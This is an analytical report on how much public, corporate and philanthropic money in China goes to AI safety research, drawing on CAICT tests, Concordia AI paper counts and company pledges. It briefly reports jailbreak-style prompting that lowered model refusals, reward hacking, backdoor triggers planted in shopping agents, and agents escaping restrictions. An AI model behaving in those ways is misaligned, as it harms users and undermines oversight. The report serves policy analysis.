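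Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent went further, saying the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. That would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear agreement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI in general terms, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two governments were also disputing new American limits on chip exports, so Xi had good reason to keep the conversation friendly whatever he thought about loss of control.

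UDN reported that the next round would take place on 27 November and that the two teams were still working out the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both members of the association, could contribute more to that subject than trade officials. It is unconfirmed whether the November round took place or whether anyone from either institution was invited.

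## Public money and the research it supports

The Chinese state probably pays for most of the country's AI safety research, mainly through university professors' salaries, support for laboratories that test models, and general research grants. This funding mostly has no separate figure for safety, so the share of public AI money that goes to safety has not been calculated. The research is easier to track. Concordia AI counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the half-year before May 2024, and reportedly counted 57 in April 2026.

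### Grants and legal promises

In October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI. According to AI Safety in China, the article says the government will support AI research and development and the provision of data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. Laws of this kind give officials a duty but leave the amount of funding to later budgets. Because the article covers both development and oversight, a ministry could comply with almost any balance between them.

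Grants are better evidence, since somebody has to decide on an amount. In 2023 the NSFC invited proposals for research on generative AI and reportedly offered small grants for alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That is close to what the scientists wanted. But a few small grants from one competition are weak evidence of safety's share of the NSFC's AI funding without knowing how much it spent on other AI work.

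The NSFC and the science ministry's key research programmes are also where a proper count could begin, since the Science and Technology Policy Institute found that both published enough for analysts to examine everything they funded. Someone could search their project titles and summaries for terms such as "alignment" or "model evaluation", add up the awards and compare the total with all their AI grants. The count would cover only a small part of state research money, and some projects would be hard to classify. Without such a count, the amount is unknown and may not be small.

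Local government spending on AI safety is harder to trace. By May 2024, China's three biggest AI hubs had all issued policies on large models or artificial general intelligence. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes these policies as mainly intended to speed up development, with some provisions on ethics and testing. A city that paid for safety tests under one of these policies could easily record the money as industrial support.

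Some spending on AI safety may not be counted as AI policy. China recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Concordia AI mentions in its summary of the government's November 2025 white paper on arms control. Preventing people from using AI to make chemical weapons is clearly AI safety work, but the cost of the workshop presumably appears in a diplomatic or arms control budget.

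### The state-backed laboratories

In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino argues that the main obstacle to AI safety in China is a lack of money and jobs, more than a lack of concern. He names the Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, CAICT and the standards committee TC260 as the country's largest AI safety institutions. None works primarily on safety, which has to compete with their other work for resources. Even if all their total budgets were known, they would not show how much is spent on safety.

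The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to an exception. It has a dedicated programme on safe and trustworthy AI, and in 2026 it released a safety platform called Shu'an (书安). It also does capability work, developing the InternLM family of language models. Corvino reports that the laboratory accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research.

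Two of its early benchmarks show how much safety work can vary within one laboratory. SALAD-Bench closely fits the scientists' request, with more than 200 questions on subjects that include biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and psychological manipulation. FLAMES fits it only in part, because it tests whether a model follows Chinese values such as harmony as well as standard principles of harmlessness.

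The laboratory later built a more realistic test of hacking, PACEbench, with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. PACEbench places a model in a network of several machines, some with real defences, and does not tell it which are vulnerable. The researchers tested seven frontier models in 2025. Some could exploit a single weakness, but they did much worse in complex networks, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall. According to Concordia AI, the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion was soon out of date, as Anthropic's Mythos has alarmed governments with its hacking ability. Such tests are a recurring expense because their results soon stop describing the best models.

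At BAAI, Corvino gives the Emu3.5 model as an example of work with no obvious connection to safety.

TC260 writes standards, which takes few people. Corvino calls its AI safety working group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China, but says it offers few positions. According to AI Safety in China, the four vice-chairs under Zhou Bowen come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. Their employers presumably pay them for this work as part of their ordinary jobs.

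Three of the four vice-chairs come from organisations that work on policing or network security. TC260's priorities for 2026 are similarly mixed, and include the safety of AI agents and guardrails for AI systems as well as data security, services that imitate human personalities and the protection of personal information. Zhou called on the working group at its first meeting to anticipate frontier risks and explore how countries could recognise each other's test results.

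Beijing-AISI, the city institute that Zeng Yi directs, would be the best place to look for a clear figure on safety spending. It works only on safety and governance, so its total budget would be close to a safety budget. An outsider would still have to check whether the institute or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng is a professor, paid his colleagues. Only part of the cost of the "Safe AI Foundation Model", one of the institute's first projects, would count as safety spending, because a general-purpose model has many other uses.

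CnAISDA adds nothing to this list of budgets, since it has none that anyone knows of.

### What CAICT tests

CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and still runs it. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, compared three Chinese safety evaluations in the summer of 2025 and found that CAICT's was clearly the most regularly updated. One reason he gives is that CAICT works with China's AI industry alliance, which gets companies to take part.

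The original benchmark included questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humans. The update that CAICT published in May 2025 reported only on hallucination. In the results that Ding discusses in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, all 15 models had a hallucination rate above 10 percent. Ding first concluded that CAICT was narrowing its tests, but later withdrew this when he found a detailed set of tests on coding models that he had missed. He reads Chinese and follows CAICT closely, so his mistake is a good reason not to assume that a Chinese public body has done or spent nothing just because no record has been found.

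The coding tests covered 15 open-source models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT released ratings in July 2025 and full results that November. Testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and turn code into text. Some tests measured ordinary failures such as faulty code, while others measured misuse.

The models did poorly on the misuse tests. Concordia AI reports that non-experts who described what they wanted got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time when testers used more advanced prompting tricks, and resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes 53.7 percent of the time. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable".

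This publicly supported work addresses a risk that the scientists named, and its results should worry the companies. But ChinAI notes that CAICT withholds the models' names in most of its published results. Customers therefore cannot use most of the results to choose a safer model, and outside researchers cannot easily repeat the tests.

Other tests are harder to classify. CAICT and the payments company Ant Group examined DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes involved "sensitive categories", which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. If "sensitive" covers political topics, as it often does in Chinese content rules, the test was partly about censorship. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to induce it. That content could involve weapons, insults or politics,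 depending on what CAICT counted as harmful.

CAICT scheduled its 2026 tests for June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. The tests fall into five categories: the AI system itself, development platforms, applications, infrastructure and the use of AI for security work. They cover the safety of coding models, but also AI smartphones and how well agents automate security tasks. The agent test measures how useful a security product is, so counting the whole programme's cost as AI safety spending would overstate that spending.

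Companies register for these tests. If they pay CAICT a fee, private money funds some of the testing, even though a ministry's think tank carries it out.

CAICT's priorities help explain why so few of its recent tests concern loss of control. In a November 2025 report, it proposed ranking risks by the severity and likelihood of the harm and the maturity of the technology. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which it considered likely but not very severe. Loss of control got medium-to-low priority because CAICT considered it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and judged the technology to be immature.

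This ranking method conflicts with the argument for the one-third funding call. Bengio and colleagues wanted money early because the research might take a long time. CAICT gives a risk lower priority when the technology is immature, so loss of control would rise in its ranking only as the danger got closer, when there might be too little time left for the research.

However, CAICT did ask for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, and it was ranking governance measures, not research grants. A ministry could accept the ranking and postpone new rules on loss of control while still paying for research on it. The omission of biological, chemical and nuclear misuse is harder to defend. Concordia AI found it surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed those dangers in public.

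CAICT itself acknowledged the difference in emphasis, writing that foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Officials also take part directly in some of CAICT's work. ChinAI lists four authors for CAICT's 2025 report on safety governance, with affiliations at CAICT, the industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.

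### Why no safety share can be calculated

A total for public spending on safety would have to include grants from the NSFC, the science ministry and local governments, as well as the safety staff and computing costs of state-backed laboratories. It would also have to include part of university salaries, because the state pays a professor who spends half her time on alignment even if she has no grant. The total for all public AI research has the same gaps on a larger scale, and the 7.7 trillion yuan in government guidance funds cannot be used as a substitute for it.

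Adding up all the money labelled anquan would not solve the problem. Matt Sheehan says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies spend many staff hours on the tests that regulators require, and that the overwhelming majority of those hours go to political and social content. If public bodies divide their effort the same way, most money labelled anquan would pay for things the scientists did not ask for.

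The label also misses relevant work. Suppose a city spends 100 million yuan on AI anquan, of which 70 million goes to content controls, 20 million to network protection and 10 million to tests for dangerous abilities. It also gives a university 15 million yuan for alignment under the heading of machine learning. Counting by the label gives 100 million yuan, four times the 25 million that went to AI safety. In a city with few content controls and a strong university, the count could be too low. Nobody can correct for the error without knowing how the money was divided.

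Classifying projects by what they study would be far more useful than any total for anquan. Concordia AI already classifies papers this way. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* left out work on the security of data, computing facilities and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It kept work on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons and on the ability of models to withstand deliberate attempts to mislead them. An auditor could apply the same rules to a list of grants, but would still need the amount of each grant and some way to count salaries.

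### How Concordia AI counts papers

For its spring 2024 report, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints (papers released before peer review) from April 2023 to May 2024. It included a paper if Chinese authors had contributed substantially and the research concerned frontier models, primarily large models or AI models for scientific research. Leaving out safety research on smaller models made the set clearer but excluded many relevant papers. The later figures are from its July 2026 report, as given in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

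| Period | Papers per month | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | Seven-month average |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | One month |
| April 2026 | 57 | One month |

The papers in the 2024 set cover much of the research the scientists had in mind. Alignment was the most common subject. Tianjin University researchers tested models for power-seeking and self-awareness, and Yang Yaodong of Peking University worked on having weaker models correct stronger ones. A group from Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China built a test for the misuse of AI in chemistry. Peking University and WeChat AI researchers hid triggers in AI agents that shop online to see whether an attacker could make them misbehave.

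Few of the papers are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Concordia AI says this is partly because its count excludes work on smaller models, which many interpretability researchers study. The set also includes work on watermarks and deepfake detection, which is useful but only distantly related to loss of control.

The increase since 2024 is probably real, but the four figures are only roughly comparable because two are for single months and the others are averages, which smooth out monthly variation. The gap of 21 between June 2025 and April 2026 is about twice the usual chance variation if papers appear at random around a steady rate, so chance could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Preprints also tend to bunch around conference deadlines. The jump from 15 to 57 is too big for chance or bunching to matter much.

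A more serious problem is that the count can rise without any growth in safety research. If a professor spent 2022 finding ways to fool image classifiers, her papers would have been outside Concordia AI's definition because the models were small. If she does the same work on a large language model in 2026, her papers count. Many researchers have made this switch, so part of the increase probably reflects a change in the models they test rather than new interest in safety. EconoTimes does not explain how Concordia AI selected the later papers, and any change in the selection rules could raise or lower the figures.

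The number of research groups is even harder to compare. In 2024 Concordia AI counted 11, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. To qualify, a group needed at least one member who had been among the last two or three authors, who usually lead the research, on three or more papers. The first edition, in October 2023, had listed 13 groups. Concordia AI had since raised the standard and merged two groups at Tsinghua, so the number fell even though the field was growing.

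By July 2026 it had identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. If the standard was still three papers, one would expect this from higher output, since a group that publishes more meets it more easily. The figure is a good guide to where the work takes place but a much weaker guide to how many people do it, because a group can be one professor with a few students or a whole department.

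### Safety compared with AI research as a whole

Concordia AI's monthly count of Chinese AI safety papers rose almost fourfold in a little over two years. Safety's share of Chinese AI research has probably grown too, because the whole field was already very large in 2024 and is unlikely to have grown as fast. No matching count of all Chinese AI papers is available to confirm this. The worldwide estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety doesn't help, because it uses a different definition and doesn't show change over time.

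The answer may be different if safety research is compared only with other research on frontier models. Work on large language models has grown extremely fast since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so safety papers could have grown almost fourfold since early 2024 just by keeping pace with it. This comparison is fairer, since Concordia AI counts only safety papers about frontier models, but it also has the weakest evidence.

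A separate count supports the view that Chinese interest has grown quickly. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* gives counts of accepted papers on "responsible AI" from the AI Index, a yearly survey by Stanford University. The United States had 788 in 2024 and China had 322, but China moved ahead in 2025. Unless American output fell, China's total must have more than doubled in a year.

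"Responsible AI" includes bias and governance as well as alignment and interpretability, so most of the extra papers could concern subjects other than extreme risks. The AI Index also describes the change as consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications, which fits with safety papers having increased along with other AI research. The United States still had more papers in the category from 2019 to 2025 as a whole.

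### New money or ordinary academic interest

One explanation for the growth is that the state began paying for safety research after the scientists asked for it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety programme, Beijing-AISI and the NSFC's reported grants for alignment all fit this explanation. The other is that university researchers became interested in large models, noticed that safety was a good subject for papers and funded the work from their existing salaries and grants.

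The timing of the first increase suggests that existing budgets paid for it. Output rose from 6 papers a month to nearly 15 by spring 2024, before the Third Plenum mentioned AI safety and Beijing-AISI opened. The NSFC's 2023 call is unlikely to have produced many finished papers by then, because researchers have to win a grant, do the work and write it up. A simpler explanation is the release of ChatGPT and other powerful models, which gave researchers something new to test.

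The standing of the lead researchers also suggests that the work draws on existing budgets. In 2024, eight of the 11 groups had a leading safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked among the most-cited 2 percent of scientists in their field. Established professors like these usually already have students, computers and general grants, so they can start a safety project without seeking safety funding.

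The cause of the growth after 2024 is less clear, since the cities and the Party had taken up the subject by then. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has the best-known safety programme, can account for only a small part of it. If the laboratory contributed to one in ten papers in April 2026, that was about six of the 57. Even if new money paid for all six and the laboratory had published none in early 2024, they would make up only about a seventh of the increase since then. Most of its papers probably also have coauthors elsewhere, as is usual in this kind of research, so other budgets probably paid for some of the six.

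Producing all these papers would not take much money. If each cost 500,000 yuan, a figure chosen only for illustration, a year's output at the April 2026 rate of publication would cost 342 million yuan, or about $49 million. That is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on non-defence research in 2018. At 2 million yuan each, the papers would still cost only about a third of 1 percent. The $60 billion covers every field of research, so these percentages do not measure the share spent on safety. The comparison does show that general budgets could have absorbed the entire increase without a new safety programme.

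Much of the policy research is probably funded the same way. In November 2025 Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, with contributions from around 40 experts. They proposed a shared early-warning system and emergency procedures that could include stopping the use of a dangerous model. Around the same time Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the State Council should have the power to suspend AI development that posed an extreme risk. Neither work would appear in Concordia AI's technical count, and both relied largely on people who already had salaries.

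The shortage of jobs is further evidence against a large flow of new money. Corvino writes in ChinaTalk that someone in China who wants to work on AI safety has few options beyond an underfunded PhD and a handful of positions. He bases this on his own experience and conversations, not a survey. Still, a big new programme would normally create jobs that people in the field could see. If he is right, many of the students who write these papers will leave for other work when they graduate. The number of papers could then keep rising while the number of experienced safety researchers hardly changed.

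Existing budgets therefore explain the growth better, especially before 2025, though new public money may have helped in particular places. Those budgets are still mostly public money, since the state funds China's leading universities. The Oxford signatories asked governments to pay for academic safety research, and to some extent the Chinese government does so without having decided to. This affects what gets studied, because professors who choose their own subjects can move on when another becomes fashionable and have little reason to take up slow or unpopular problems. Earmarked grants could keep people working on interpretability, for instance, even when other subjects offered quicker papers.

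It should be possible to find out whether funders asked for safety research or simply paid for a professor's general work on AI. Researchers normally thank their funders at the end of a paper, often with a grant number, and Concordia AI has published its list of papers. Someone with time and good Chinese could look up the grants behind a few hundred of them. Interest in the subject is growing. Corvino's essay appeared on 5 October 2026, and ten days later Concordia AI included AI safety funding among the topics of its regular brief.

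## Company spending and private donations

The scientists addressed their call to spend one-third of AI R&D budgets on safety to companies first, but no Chinese developer seems to have publicly accepted it, rejected it or disclosed what share it spends on safety. That includes Zhipu AI and ByteDance, whose senior people signed the Beijing version in March 2024. Either company may still spend a good deal on safety. Developers have ordinary reasons to keep the figure private, since competitors could learn something about their costs from it and critics could attack it.

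The safety share should be easier to work out for a company than for the state, because listed companies must publish accounts, usually with a figure for research and development. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of impressions from that year's World AI Conference, describes Chinese AI firms as listing or preparing to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong. Safety spending is harder to identify in such accounts. Chinese model laboratories have mostly left safety and alignment to the company's general compliance system, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】字節跳動Seed成立安全與對齊部門，加強智能體風險防範* (2026). A company organised this way could employ dozens of safety staff without including any of them in its research budget.

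### What the companies promised

Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. The signatories agreed to assess severe risks throughout a system's life and to define which risks they would consider intolerable. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, they also agreed to specify what they would do if a model came close to posing one of those risks, and to publish an account of how they were carrying out the commitments. Keeping these promises would require companies to spend money on testing, but not any particular share of their budgets.

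All three companies also signed the domestic pledge of 24 December 2024, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and ten others. The AI Industry Alliance of China, which works closely with CAICT, organised the pledge. The signatories agreed to allocate resources to dedicated safety teams, which was the closest they came to a funding promise. Concordia AI's summary gives no sum, budget share or minimum team size, so a company with thousands of engineers could comply by redesignating two of them as a safety team.

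CAICT followed up by asking the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also pointed them to the risk frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. The request was a good opportunity to ask about budgets, especially as the companies had also promised more transparency and outside oversight, but Concordia does not mention any such question.

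The signatories agreed to tests such as red teaming (adversarial testing), but this promise commits them to less than it seems to. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that in Chinese standards, red teaming can mean running the compulsory question bank, which reflects political priorities. A company could therefore truthfully report a large red-teaming effort that had little to do with weapons or loss of control.

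Concordia thought the Seoul text was stronger on risk thresholds but called the domestic pledge, which had far more Chinese signatories, the strongest collective position Chinese industry had yet taken. Both are voluntary, and voluntary promises have not held up well elsewhere either. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute graded developers in several countries and gave none better than a C- for existential safety. It also urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from an earlier commitment to pause development.

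### Safety work inside the companies

DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks and kept the results to itself. But Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing before releasing its v3.2 model in late 2025. Both reports could be true, because outsiders can't tell private testing from no testing. The secrecy is a bigger problem for DeepSeek than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers, because anyone can download v3.2, and people who build on it need to know what the tests found.

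Other companies have revealed more about their methods, but not about what those methods cost. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* notes that Alibaba published a report in 2025 on its alignment measures, red teaming and content screening. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI reported that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that Moonshot had curbed the offensive cyber abilities of its Kimi model. It also covered how DeepSeek limits reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to score well without doing the task. A staged release has a commercial cost because customers have to wait, but a safety budget would not include that cost.

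ByteDance has shown the clearest sign of new effort. On 13 October 2026 Chinese media reported an internal email announcing a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, within the company's AI research unit, Seed. Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. ByteDance's Responsible AI team and some of its chat-model staff are moving into it. Its work includes writing rules for how models should behave, training models to follow them and building safeguards, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. It is also meant to guard against the misuse of advanced models in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, reported that Seed was the first Chinese frontier laboratory to set up a separate department for this work.

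Seed is recruiting ten researchers for the department, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. That is far less than a third of the research staff at a company of ByteDance's size. More importantly, The News' *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that the new team has been promised computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of the teams that build frontier models. ByteDance will be spending a substantial amount on safety if this means as many chips as one of those teams has, but the amount could be small if it only means access to the same machines on similar terms.

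The reorganisation will also make spending harder to interpret. Staff who move into a research unit from elsewhere in the company start to count towards its research budget, so ByteDance's reported safety share could rise without any new hiring. A useful disclosure would separate transferred staff from new hires and give the department's computing budget.

ByteDance has a commercial reason for the change. The Seed team believes that safety and alignment now determine whether a model can be used on a large scale, etnet reports. This makes sense for AI agents, because a customer who lets an agent handle payments will care whether it stays within its instructions. It is less clear that ByteDance would have the same reason to fund safety work on biological weapons.

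### Safety testing as a business

Some Chinese companies pay outsiders for safety work, in a market that the CAC's rules largely created. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, before a company can offer the public a chatbot that might influence opinion, it must prepare paperwork that includes a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. In the compulsory tests, the model must also avoid refusing too many harmless questions. The requirements are the same for a five-person start-up as for Alibaba.

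A ChinaTalk writor posed as the founder of a student start-up and asked vendors on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, what they would charge to handle the regulatory filing. The quotes for a generative AI service ranged from 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One vendor promised to finish the documents in 15 working days and offered a full refund if the regulator rejected them. The official review typically takes two to five months. Companies can recover some of the cost, since many cities offer subsidies or computing vouchers only to those that have completed the filing.

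Most of this money is spent on anquan in the political sense. The established testing firms offer a wider range of services. BotSmart helps companies with the filing and sells tests for "ideological alignment". RealAI does compliance work but also tries to break models, monitors them after release, and researches interpretability and loss of control. SenseTime, a large AI company, has signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI, and Zhipu has said it uses NetEase to assess its models for dangerous capabilities before release. Zhipu's arrangement is close to what the scientists wanted companies to pay for. Its price is unknown, and RealAI would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it has.

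BotSmart puts the whole Chinese "AI safety" market at more than 89 billion yuan in 2024 and 113 billion in 2025, and forecasts 242 billion by 2028, with growth of 22.3 percent a year. ChinaTalk considers the numbers inflated. They are also inconsistent, because growing from 89 billion to 242 billion in four years requires about 28 percent a year.

The filing business can account for very little of that total. ChinaTalk counts more than 6,000 filings, for both algorithms and generative AI services. If all 6,000 had gone through a vendor at the highest price quoted, they would have cost 480 million yuan, about half of 1 percent of BotSmart's figure for 2024 alone. Large companies do much of the work themselves, which adds to the spending, but most of the 89 billion yuan is probably ordinary cybersecurity and other products sold as anquan.

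Figures such as BotSmart's 113 billion yuan don't show how close China is to meeting the one-third call. That amount equals 23 percent of the 490 billion yuan that the Renmin University researchers expected big technology and telecoms firms to invest in AI in 2025, which could make China seem most of the way to a third. But the 113 billion is a vendor's estimate of sales, and the 490 billion covers far more than research.

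The market could become more useful if regulators changed what they ask for. ChinaTalk notes that leading Chinese companies have done badly on benchmarks for biological and chemical misuse with little reaction from the authorities, so companies have little reason to buy those tests. AI agents may change this, because a list of forbidden words does little to control a system that browses the web and makes payments. ChinaTalk expects regulators to respond by holding companies liable for what their agents do. A company that feared prosecution would want testers who seriously tried to break its product, and firms such as RealAI already offer such testing.

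### What the models' behaviour shows

Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models repeatedly to track changes over time. The first report covered 15 Chinese and foreign developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each kind, the platform gives each model a risk index that weighs its dangerous abilities against its safeguards. A model's index can therefore rise when it becomes more capable, even if its safeguards haven't weakened.

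That report, on the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index any model had reached rose over a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The results for individual model families are more informative, because a single bad model can raise a running maximum, which can never fall. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the American GPT and Claude models as consistently low-risk, while cyber risk for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen spiked early and then declined. Since most models were becoming more capable that year, the decline suggests that these three Chinese developers had improved their safeguards.

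Concordia AI reported in May that, by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. One would expect this if companies mainly do the safety work that makes them money. Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July and then reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the increase may come from changes to the tests, as often happens with a new version, but part is probably real because frontier models had become much better at hacking in the meantime.

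None of these results measures spending. A company can improve its scores cheaply, for example by training its model on refusals copied from a competitor's model, while another could spend heavily on interpretability for years and see no change in its index. If ByteDance's models do better on the platform in 2027, the new department may be the reason, but the scores will not show how much the company spent on it.

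### Why donors have not filled the gap

Private donors pay for much of the independent AI safety research in the West. Corvino, writing in ChinaTalk, estimates that they give $250 million to $600 million a year and expects the total to go well past $1 billion in 2027, once Anthropic and OpenAI have gone public. He writes that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money".

The difference in billionaire wealth explains only part of the gap in charitable giving between the United States and China. Forbes counts 989 American billionaires with a combined $8.4 trillion, just under four times the $2.2 trillion held by 539 Chinese billionaires. But charities in the United States received $557 billion in 2023, about 27 times the $21 billion received by Chinese charities.

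Charity law is another part of the explanation. Chinese charity expanded quickly after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and a series of corruption scandals followed. The Charity Law of 2016 gave charities a clear legal status and offered tax incentives, but also required them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Article 4 places charity work under Communist Party leadership. Corvino thinks the government wants private money for schools, health care and poverty relief but doesn't want charities with their own political agendas.

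This is a serious obstacle for an independent safety group. A few graduates who wanted to test Chinese models for dangerous abilities and name the worst would have to register with a government that wants the models' developers to succeed, and they would stay under its supervision afterwards. A donor would have to worry about embarrassing a national champion, which they could avoid by giving to a hospital instead.

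Companies supplied 77 percent of Chinese donations in 2023 and individuals 22 percent, while in the United States individuals gave 67 percent and companies 7 percent. This difference matters because a rich individual can back a strange idea without explaining it to anyone, while a company usually has to justify its donations to managers or shareholders. Corvino recalls that ideas about AI safety sounded like science fiction as recently as 2019. A technology company that funded AI safety would also be paying for scrutiny of its own products.

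Most Chinese donations go to familiar causes. In 2023, health received 37 percent, education 25 percent and scientific research around 10 percent. Corvino also heard people say in private that they hesitated to donate at all because of corruption.

The Charity Law is only a partial explanation. A billionaire could endow a professorship in alignment at Tsinghua, which would count as both education and research, and the political risk looks small now that Xi has said AI must stay under human control. Scientific research already gets around $2.1 billion a year in donations, and 1 percent of that would be $21 million. No such gift is publicly known, though a university might not announce one. If there are none, the most likely reason is that rich Chinese donors don't yet think of AI safety as a cause to donate to.

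Foreign donors face a stricter law, the Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016. It requires a foreign non-profit to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits received 80 to 90 percent of their funding from abroad before the law, and came to receive the same share from domestic sources in the years after it. Corvino thinks this law may matter more for AI safety than the Charity Law. He is probably right, since the donors who already care about the subject are mostly foreign. He also doubts that Beijing would allow foreign money in on a large scale even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risks. If an American foundation paid Chinese researchers to look for flaws in Chinese models, a security official could easily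 see it as a hostile operation.

The shortage of money affects careers in AI safety. Corvino met talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time but were usually expected to get a "real" job eventually. A graduate in San Francisco or London can join a small non-profit and spend years on a question that no government or big laboratory considers important. A graduate who wants to do the same in China needs a place at a university or a state-backed laboratory, where credentials and seniority count for more.

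The state leads largely because nobody else can. Such a system can do good work on problems that officials have already recognised, as CAICT's tests of coding models show, but it is much worse at finding ones they have missed. A researcher who disagrees with CAICT's ranking of loss of control has almost nowhere else to apply for funding.

### Money or belief

Corvino blames a lack of money and jobs more than a lack of concern. Others who know the field think that the people with power and money give catastrophic risk a low priority. Alvin Wang Graylin left the July 2026 conference in Shanghai with the impression that developers treat safety as a compliance obligation and already find the existing rules burdensome. His contacts close to the regulators understood safety as security and control of information. In the report by Graylin and colleagues, he writes that loss of control was largely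 absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Singer and colleagues had likewise suggested in 2025 that motivation to address catastrophic risks might be limited, in China as elsewhere. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post from the time when people were comparing Baidu's first chatbot with ChatGPT, was harsher. It dismissed an official Chinese statement on AI risk as public relations and said that nobody in China was discussing it.

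The forum post is out of date because Xi, the security ministry and the standards committee have all taken up the subject since it was written. Graylin's account is harder to dismiss. But Graylin talked to developers and contacts of the regulators, and Corvino to graduates who already cared about safety, so both could have described their contacts accurately. Paul Triolo attended the same conference as Graylin and was more hopeful, partly because he concentrated on the institutions that evaluate models. He thought the Shanghai AI Laboratory now treated safety as an engineering problem instead of a matter of following rules, but he found little public evidence that it could legally demand access to a competitor's model before release.

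A lack of money does not explain the big companies' behavior well. ByteDance could have afforded ten safety researchers in 2024, when its head of research signed the Beijing statement. It acted in 2026, after AI agents had escaped their restrictions in a series of incidents and it had come to see safety as necessary for selling its products. The company seems to have changed its mind about the risks, or at least about the business value of safety.

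Smaller developers have a better excuse. Graylin reports that chatbots and other text services earn little in China, and that several people blamed American chip restrictions for leaving laboratories with too little computing power for testing. These people want the restrictions lifted, so their argument is partly self-serving. It is still plausible that a laboratory short of chips uses them for training first, but cutting safety tests before anything else also reflects the laboratory's priorities.

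Corvino's explanation works much better for independent researchers, who have no budget to reallocate. But the government decides who may give and receive donations, and it could create a few hundred safety posts itself with a tiny part of its research budget. If it doesn't, the researchers are short of money because officials have other priorities. So the two explanations are partly about different levels of the same system, and the main constraint seems to be the people who control the money.

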